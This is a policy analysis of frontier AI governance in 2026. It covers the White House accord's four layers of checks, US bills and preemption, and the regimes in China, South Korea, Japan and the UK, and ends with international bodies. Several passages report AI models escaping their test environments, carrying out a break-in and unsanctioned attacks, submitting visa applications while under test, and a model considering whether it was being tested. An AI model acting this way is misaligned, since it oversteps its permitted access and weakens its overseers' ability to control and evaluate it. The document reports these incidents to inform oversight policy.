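The *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

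The accord sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
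- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Listed companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts. Managers assess the company's financial controls, an outside auditor checks them, and independent directors oversee the auditor, so directors and accountants will find the accord familiar. But a financial auditor works from detailed accounting rules and must register with a regulator that inspects its work. The accord provides neither the rules nor the regulator.

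The clause on hacking responds to the incidents of the summer, when models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments. The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because none of its four layers includes a danger threshold or a promise to hold back a model that crosses one. However, it calls for an outside auditor, while the Seoul text let companies decide whether to involve outsiders at all.

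The accord has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump argued that companies should do the checking because the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. That difficulty is real, but the accord itself asks outsiders to check the models.

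Policy researchers disagreed about how valuable the accord was. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. The record of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme without sanctions, supports the Atlantic Council's argument.

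### The task force and its deadlines

Trump gave the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice-chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

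*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

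The task force had already dealt with a case in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some on the social network X, after a meeting with the six companies. It listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

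| Promise | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| If possible, a meeting at which independent directors check progress | 31 January 2027 |

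The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. The board meeting is only a goal. The administration also hasn't explained how it will monitor the companies, a gap ABC News pointed out a month before the dates came out.

The schedule is also awkward because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they are supposed to check. An auditor that used that month to help write the standards would probably improve them, but it would then be judging its own work, which California's AB 1405 will forbid from 2029. The companies also have to choose their auditors without an official list of qualified ones, since California has until 2028 to decide who qualifies for its title.

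Still, these promises are much easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments because they have deadlines, such as December 31 for hiring an auditor.

### How the accord could become binding

The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to codify the four layers in laws or regulations. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". There are at least four ways to go further, two of which don't need Congress.

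#### A statute

Congress could copy the four layers into a law, as it did with much of the accounting profession's practice after Enron. The law would also have to specify what the accord leaves out: which developers are covered, what the auditor measures the controls against, who sees the report, and what happens if the report is unfavorable. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices. If they produce a usable text, legislators could refer to it in the law or have an agency review it, as FERC reviews the electricity industry's standards.

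#### Purchasing conditions

The president could require federal agencies to buy models only from developers that have all four layers in place. Trump has used purchasing this way before. In July 2025 he signed an order to stop the government from using models with ideological biases, which required agencies to put that condition in their contracts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order among his achievements.

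A contract clause would also expose a developer to fraud claims if it falsely certified that its controls worked. The defence contractor MORSECORP, for example, paid $4.6 million over a false cybersecurity score. But a later administration can remove the clause as easily as this one added it. The Pentagon suspended outside certification for its contractors with only two memos.

#### Agency rules

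An agency can turn the accord into a rule only if Congress has given it suitable authority. The Defense Production Act could probably support a new reporting duty like Biden's, perhaps one requiring companies to send their audit reports to CAISSI. It would be a much weaker basis for ordering a company to hire an auditor or delay a release. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so an ambitious rule would be harder to defend in court.

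The Federal Trade Commission could already act against a company that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, but Duball noted that he left out the commission.

#### State law

The quickest way to make the accord's commitments binding may be California's SB 53, which already requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If OpenAI added the accord's outside audit to its framework, skipping the audit would break state law. No legislature would have to act, but the developer would have to be willing to add the commitment.

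State law could also make the task force's work binding, because all three state frontier AI laws accept some equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. The accord wouldn't qualify because it has no deadlines for reporting incidents. Michael's reporting system might qualify if the government publishes it as a guidance document and its terms are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chose to report through it and then failed to do so would be breaking California law. The voluntary federal system would then be enforceable through the kind of state law that the Trump administration wants to override.

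### Preemption

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, argue that fifty sets of state AI rules would slow American companies down. Opponents reply that Congress has no rules of its own to replace them.

Trump signed an order in December 2025 against what the White House calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" in the states. The order created a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Two federal commissions were to consider whether their existing powers could displace state rules. Cancelling a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so the order itself cancelled none. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order was signed, and New York and Illinois both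 completed their laws after the order.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for legislation. It would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). By the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force.

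The accord makes preemption matter more for safety. If Congress overrode the three state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer be legally required to publish a safety framework, and Illinois's compulsory audits would never begin. The accord's audits would remain, but no authority could punish a company for dropping them.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. That makes a bill that only overrides state AI laws very unlikely. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign any bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. The parties could strike a bargain in which Democrats accept preemption and Republicans accept federal duties at least as strict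 as those in Illinois. The companies have a reason to support such a bargain, since it would give them a single set of rules.

Even without passing a law, the new majority could also use congressional committees to subpoena the accord's audit reports and the evaluations that CAISSI no longer publishes.

### Bills and company plans

The bills from the outgoing Congress lapse on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is very close to the example proposal. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and weights on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and would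 be fined at least $1 million a day for a violation.

Even that bill mainly makes release depend on cooperation. Unless Congress added a rule about results, a developer that gave the department everything it asked for could still release a model with terrible test results. The bill would at least end CAISSI's main problem, which is its reliance on voluntary cooperation.

The draft Great American AI Act would license independent verification organisations. As with California's SB 813, licensing auditors would not require developers to hire one or set a standard for the audit. Its value would depend on a separate duty to get audited. If Congress adopted the licensing scheme and preempted state laws without imposing that duty, developers would face less outside checking than Illinois already requires.

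Another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was before the House in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI.

Some companies now ask for more than most of these bills would impose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

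The power over training is the most important part of this plan, because the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. The waiting period addresses a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than anyone can check the results. It would also give evaluators a known amount of time, which neither CAISSI nor the EU's AI Office can currently count on. Deciding when a model is "much stronger" would be hard, because Anthropic's thresholds proved ambiguous and a developer in a race would have an incentive to argue that its new model was only slightly better.

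Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for compulsory testing. It proposes combining a developer's own evaluations, independent assessment by qualified outsiders and, for models at the "true frontier", government testing before release. Microsoft argues that these models need direct government scrutiny because they may have new abilities, and because the government has expertise and sensitive data that private testers don't. The paper also calls for a debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

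Both companies would therefore make the June framework's voluntary tests mandatory. Congress would also have to fund them. With $10 million a year, CAISSI could hardly test every frontier model in depth before release, and with too few testers, mandatory tests would either delay every launch or become a formality.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Strict rules can protect large developers from competition because start-ups may be unable to afford the audits and compliance staff that large developers can easily pay for.

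Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, and Amodei replied that month in a statement on American AI leadership. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The $500 million revenue threshold is a good answer to the accusation for SB 53, but a less complete one for the November plan, because a government that can block training runs could also block those of a rival that is catching up.

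But parts of that plan would burden the leading developers most. A pause of 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model would mainly slow the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Microsoft and Anthropic also disagree with some of their competitors about how much the government should do, which makes a shared scheme to shut out newcomers less plausible. Self-interest may still play a part, and the better test for it is who writes the criteria and who can reject them.

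By that test, Sacks's objection applies more strongly to the accord than to the plan. Six of the richest companies in the industry write the standards together, and each then hires its own auditor. NERC's members also drafted the rules for their own industry, but FERC could send a draft back.

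## China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

A company in China must complete a government filing before offering a chatbot to the public. None of the other three countries has such a strong control before release. South Korea has safety duties for the largest models but has delayed enforcing them, Japan relies mainly on advice, and the United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers.

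### From a committee document to a Chinese filing

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The article doesn't explain what a service must do to pass. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, provided that detail in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standards for European industry, this document sets a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

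It requires a company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as inciting separatism, discriminating by age or revealing trade secrets. The company should update the questions every month. It then puts at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it ought to answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything. That set includes questions about China's political system and history.

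The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, and it submits the report with its filing. It can report that it failed a requirement if it explains why and how it plans to comply, so the officials who handle the filing make the final decision. By the end of 2024, they had registered 302 services.

The 90% rule then entered a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard basic requirements for security of generative artificial intelligence services* dates the public consultation to May 2024 and the adoption to April 2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, 20 months after the committee's document, which companies could use in the meantime. The EU took more than twice as long to bring its first AI Act standard from request to legal effect, and had no interim text for high-risk systems. The Standardization Administration of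 China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) names DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the police ministry among the drafting organisations.

### Recommended and mandatory standards in China

The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks it as a recommended standard, and an online standards shop also lists it as one (*GB/T 45654-2025*). China's Standardisation Law requires companies to follow mandatory standards, which have plain GB numbers, but lets them choose whether to follow recommended ones. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory.

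GB/T 45654 is voluntary, but its introduction describes it as support for filing and testing, so a company that ignores it for a public chatbot would still have to persuade the officials who review its filing by some other means. Unlike in the EU, following the standard creates no presumption of conformity, and officials can ask the model their own questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that they were doing so.

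CSET, the American think tank that translated the standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its developers compete hard and release models quickly.

### Do the Chinese rules cover frontier risks?

The 2024 document advised providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and biological weapons. It included no test for any of this. The requirements in the 2025 standard omit the advice, and none of the 31 risks is a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control. Some entries, such as "Endangering national security and national interest", are broad enough to cover dangerous answers. But they apply to what a model writes, so a model could pass without anyone testing whether it can break into a network.

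Adding cyberattacks to the list wouldn't fix this. The standard requires a minimum of only 20 questions for many of its risks. If 20 of the 2,000 questions were about cyberattacks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and a model that helped the attacker every time could still score about 99%. An average pass rate is therefore a poor way to control a rare but severe danger. Testing an agent on a simulated network would also be a better check than a list of questions.

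TC260 does discuss loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, but the framework is guidance, and developers don't have to follow it to file. The Interim Measures also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a model that a company uses only internally needs no filing, however capable it is.

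On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026). Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing system misses. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a general AI law, but no bill reached the legislature in either year. A new technical standard will probably come before a law, and its effect will depend on whether it is mandatory or tied to the filing system.

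### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes the industry, but it also regulates "high-impact AI" in fields such as health care, hiring and loans, as listed in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Article 32 sets safety duties for the most powerful AI.

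Article 32 of South Korea's AI Framework Act applies only to AI that meets three conditions, according to a letter to the science ministry from BSA (2026), a software trade association. The AI must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. California uses the same computing threshold but has no risk test, so a model could be a frontier model in California and fall outside the Korean duties. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that the draft decree left the criteria other than computation to the minister, who can therefore adjust them without returning to parliament.

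A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the company may also need measures to protect users. None of these duties includes an outside test. The ministry issued guidelines on them the day the act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, but the guidelines aren't binding.

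#### The dispute over incident reports

In the summer of 2026 the ministry consulted on a draft binding notice. The notice would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to describe the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat.

BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to wait until a review of the act was complete. It argued that the draft's definition of an incident was too vague because fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy and property, so companies might have to report trivial errors. It also argued that companies might assess fewer risks to have less to report. BSA wants the reporting duty limited to serious harm such as death, major injury or substantial damage to property.

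That change would give the Korean rule the main weakness of California's reporting rule, which may not cover incidents that injure nobody, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The vaguer Korean draft might well have covered that break-in. BSA has a stronger case on the final report, because 15 days is often too short to establish what happened. Anthropic, for example, found a fourth break-in by its models the month after it announced the first three.

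BSA also objected that a company could take on every Article 32 duty by fine-tuning somebody else's model. If the extra training pushed the total past 10^26, the company would have to assess risks from earlier training that it had never seen, while the original developer might have no duties. The ministry could solve this by dividing the duties between the two.

#### Enforcement after the grace period

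The ministry can investigate a suspected breach. It can also order the company to stop or correct the breach, as Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* mentions. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a breach of Article 32 brings no fine before then. California's maximum for a single violation is about fifty times higher.

For now even this is on hold, because the government promised a grace period of at least a year for both investigations and fines, according to Yoo (2026) in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The pause on investigations probably matters more to frontier developers than the pause on fines, because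 they could easily afford the fine, but an investigation might reveal something they would rather keep private.

Parliament could still make the act stricter. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. That power would be a much better basis for the example proposal than Article 32.

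The government's own plans are more cautious. On 6 November its national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. But *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports an exception. The committee wants legislation quickly if misuse of AI actually endangers people's lives, safety or rights and existing law can't deal with it. The bill on high-risk models fits the preference for amendments, but its supporters would have to show that the danger already exists.

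South Korea's AI Safety Institute could test AI models. Article 12 of the act, as listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), concerns the institute, and Article 30 covers support for verification and certification. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes the institute's work on a national system for evaluating AI safety. But the ministry holds the power to investigate companies, so the institute would normally need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

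### Japan's promotion law

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. It has no fines, no licences and no special category for frontier models. Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 tells the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice. A company that rejects the advice faces no penalty under the Act, though older laws on privacy, copyright and computer crime still apply.

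Japan sets out the details in guidance. In April 2024, two ministries published AI Guidelines for Business, in which they asked developers of advanced AI to follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed on. The code calls for testing before release, including by outsiders, so Japan officially recommends, but does not require, something like the testing half of the example proposal.

Official requests can still have some effect. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, Japan's Cabinet Office asked the chatbot's owner to improve its safeguards, and a minister said the government would consider legal measures if nothing changed. Other governments were investigating Grok at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much Japan's request contributed. Advice of this kind probably works best on a company that has customers in Japan and a public scandal to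 end, and a dangerous capability known only to its developer creates no such pressure.

Public purchasing gives the government more control. Since May 2025, a Digital Agency guideline has told each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer, look for high-risk uses of generative AI, and use checklists when buying systems and writing contracts. A supplier that accepts a safety term in its contract has a duty that a court can enforce, even though the AI Promotion Act imposes none. The checklists cover whether a system is safe for the ministry to use. The Digital Agency could add a question about whether independent evaluators had tested the underlying model for cyberattacks, and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming, could judge the answer. A bad answer would lose the developer a sale to the Japanese government, but the developer could still release the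 model.

### Britain's tests by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. No act of Parliament created it, so no law defines its powers, and ministers could change its role or close it without a vote in Parliament. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

#### What access it gets

Each developer decides what the institute can see. In 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse, all for the institute's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with the institute and to publish joint research.

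These arrangements are fragile. The British government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which includes work with the institute, is expressly voluntary and not legally binding, so a court could not enforce it against a developer that stopped cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore entitled to withhold new models, as reports in September 2026 suggested they might.

#### What it can publish

The institute has become much more open about its results. In May 2024 it published tests of five models under colour names, so readers couldn't tell which company had made each one. Its December 2026 report on the Zero Energy test named GPT-6.2 Astra.

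It also publishes findings that are unflattering to developers, such as the unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra and how often a Claude model considered that it might be in a test. This suggests that developers don't control its conclusions. But the government does not appear to have published the testing agreements, so outsiders can't check whether a developer may delay a report or remove parts of it. They also can't check how many tests never lead to a report.

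#### The missing bill

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto, and the new government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the UK's AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. The government has not introduced that bill. Lord Holmes proposed a separate AI authority in a private member's bill, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

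The Commons business committee's report of November 2026 has reopened the question. The government normally answers committee reports within two months, so a formal reply is due around mid-January 2027. The business secretary rejected mandatory tests in early December, which suggests that the reply will reject them too.

Britain's voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI became the basis for a technical specification at the standards body ETSI, as Sotiropoulos explains in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. Like the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, the code covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks that AI systems carry out.

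### The example proposal in the four countries

The table applies the law as it stood in early December 2026.

| | Who could require the test | Who would run it | Who could stop the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | The internet regulator, if it made the test part of the filing | The company or an assessor it hires, with possible checks by officials | The regulator, for services to the public in mainland China |
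| South Korea | Probably nobody, though the ministry could try to add it to the rules under Article 32 | The developer, or the AI Safety Institute by agreement | The ministry, but only by ordering an end to a breach of the act |
| Japan | A public buyer, as a condition of sale | The developer, or the AI Safety Institute by agreement | The developer |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | The developer |

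Chinese regulators can delay a model's launch but don't require a frontier safety test, while Britain runs such tests but can't delay a launch. China's gap looks easier to close on paper, since its regulator already controls launches and could ask for one more report. But the company would still be testing its own model or paying the tester. Chinese developers also often publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A chatbot filing can't reverse that release, so the test would have to happen before the weights went online.

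In Britain, a short law could require developers to give the institute access a fixed time before release. This would protect the tests if OpenAI or Anthropic became less willing to cooperate, but it might make them shallower. Legislators would find it hard to list everything that OpenAI handed over in 2025, and a developer that resented the law could supply only what it required. They could reduce this risk by copying the EU's rule that evaluators may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

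The British government objects that a country which regulates alone could lose access to foreign models. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code and stayed, which counts against this objection, but the EU is a much larger market than Britain. South Korea is a closer comparison because it is a medium-sized economy whose rules apply to foreign companies. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration already advises American firms to check their compliance before they launch there. If the grace period ends in 2027 and those firms keep selling their newest models in South Korea, the objection will be harder to sustain against a rule as light as Korea's. That would not show how the firms would respond to a government with the power to delay a release.

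## International agreements and how they enter national law, 2023 to 2026

A government that fears regulating alone can try to agree on a common rule with others. Most such agreements don't bind companies until each country puts them into its own law. Proposals for AI often cite banking, where countries have put common rules into national law for decades without a treaty.

### How a banking standard becomes law

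The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. Under its *Charter*, the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force". Members decide by consensus. They commit to enacting each standard by an agreed date and to letting other members review the result. The standards are minimums, so any country can set stricter rules.

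One of these standards deals with banks that run out of cash, as several did in the financial crisis of 2007–09. The committee agreed on it in 2010 and revised it in 2013. It requires a bank to hold enough assets that it can quickly sell to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

Three American regulators proposed a matching rule in late 2013, took public comments and issued the final version in October 2014. Congress didn't need to vote because it had already given the regulators the power to make such rules. The minimum ratio of liquid assets to expected outflows was 80% from January 2015 and 100% from January 2017, two years ahead of the Basel timetable. A bank with $90 billion in liquid assets and $100 billion in expected outflows would have complied in 2015 but not in 2017.

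The peer review began in April 2016 with a self-assessment by the American regulators. A team led by a Bank of Mexico official, with experts from India and the Netherlands, then checked their answers and met regulators and banks. Further panels reviewed the draft. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III LCR regulations* (2017) gave the US rule the top grade, "compliant". The regulators still objected in writing to a finding about bonds issued by two government-sponsored lending systems, although the team considered the finding immaterial.

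China also got the top grade and the EU got the next grade down, according to the Basel Committee's *Implementation assessments of the LCR in China, the European Union* (2017). A low grade carries no fine, yet members had already corrected the vast majority of the more than 200 deviations that reviewers found across all the members, according to a committee statement reposted by riskcompliance.biz. ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50* recounts that some members complained the reviews were too mechanical. Peer pressure has been weaker where more money was at stake. In 2014 the committee gave the EU's capital rules its second-lowest grade, but the EU kept some of the deviations.

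Banks also have a commercial reason to want good rules at home. To open an American branch, a foreign bank generally has to show the Federal Reserve that its home authority supervises it comprehensively.

The review compared American regulations with the Basel text. It did not check whether individual banks had enough cash or whether supervisors did their jobs. The standard also covers only internationally active banks, and in 2019 American regulators exempted some mid-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from their version. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve later estimated that the bank would have failed to meet the old requirement in February.

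### What exists for AI

Nothing comparable binds governments on frontier AI. The nearest equivalents are a code of conduct, a reporting scheme, a treaty and a network of testing bodies.

| Instrument | Members | Duties | Checking | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7 countries and the EU endorsed it; any developer may follow it | Eleven recommended actions, including testing, incident reporting and security | None | Voluntary guidance |
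| OECD reporting scheme, February 2025 | Developers that volunteer | Answer a questionnaire on how they apply the code | The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them | 20 organisations had reported by September 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the US, Canada and Japan | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Countries report to a conference of the parties | Needs five ratifications; had none by mid-2025 |
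| Network of AI testing institutes, November 2024 | Bodies from nine countries and the EU | Share methods and run joint tests | None | Active under a new name since December 2025 |

The G7 Research Group counts 24 commitments on AI at the G7's 2018 summit, almost none in the next four years, six at Hiroshima in 2023 and 25 in 2024. No government promised to put the Hiroshima code into law, but it has had more influence than most G7 commitments on AI because Japan built its national guidelines around it and the OECD turned it into a questionnaire. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have all filled it in. The companies answer in their own words and nobody checks the answers, so the scheme is closer to a developer's transparency report than to a Basel review.

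The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty in the table. The treaty would bind the countries that ratify it, including on how their public authorities use AI. Each country can either apply the treaty's duties to private companies or deal with the risks in some other way. The treaty excludes national defence and most research and development. It provides for countries to consider whether some uses need a ban, but sets no tests or danger thresholds for models.

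Ratifying the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would change little for a frontier developer. The EU intends to implement the treaty mainly through the AI Act, which already requires more. In Britain, Parliament would have to pass a law to give the treaty domestic effect. The Biden administration signed it for the United States, but a signature alone doesn't make its duties binding.

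The network of institutes looks most like a future Basel Committee because its members do technical work. It includes the British, American, Japanese and South Korean testing bodies and the EU's AI Office, but no Chinese body. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 the network extended this work to agents and cybersecurity.

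Most institutes in the network lack regulatory authority in their own countries. A bank regulator can promise its foreign counterparts that it will enact a rule because it has the power to do so. Few of the institutes besides the AI Office can even make a developer hand over a model. An agreement among them on how to run a cyberattack test would be useful, but most would still need a new national law before they could require developers to undergo it.

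### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G20 and then G7 counterparts. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Solomon said the body would evaluate models before release, which is the testing half of the example proposal.

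That would go well beyond what the FSB does. The G20 countries created the FSB in 2009 to watch for risks to the financial system and coordinate their regulators. It can't make law, and it doesn't test banks' products before they go on sale. Its work on AI so far fits that role. Claims Journal (2026) reported in April that the FSB was collecting information from its members on Anthropic's Mythos model, to help regulators judge the risk of autonomous cyberattacks.

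A board that only shared information could start quickly with a small staff, but one that tested models would need secure computers, skilled evaluators and access that developers might refuse. A testing board could delay a release only if countries passed laws making release depend on its findings. Canada hasn't publicly settled on which kind it wants. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Solomon told reporters on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly.

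### What governments have written down and what they have only said

On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The wording does not commit any country to act. The same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

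The EU renewed its own push for a global pact after the American midterm elections. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU hopes a weaker Trump will make agreement easier, and Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, G20 and UN. The November open letter also asked EU leaders to back Canada's board. A new Congress could help by passing a domestic law that an international agreement could build on, but it can't negotiate for the president.

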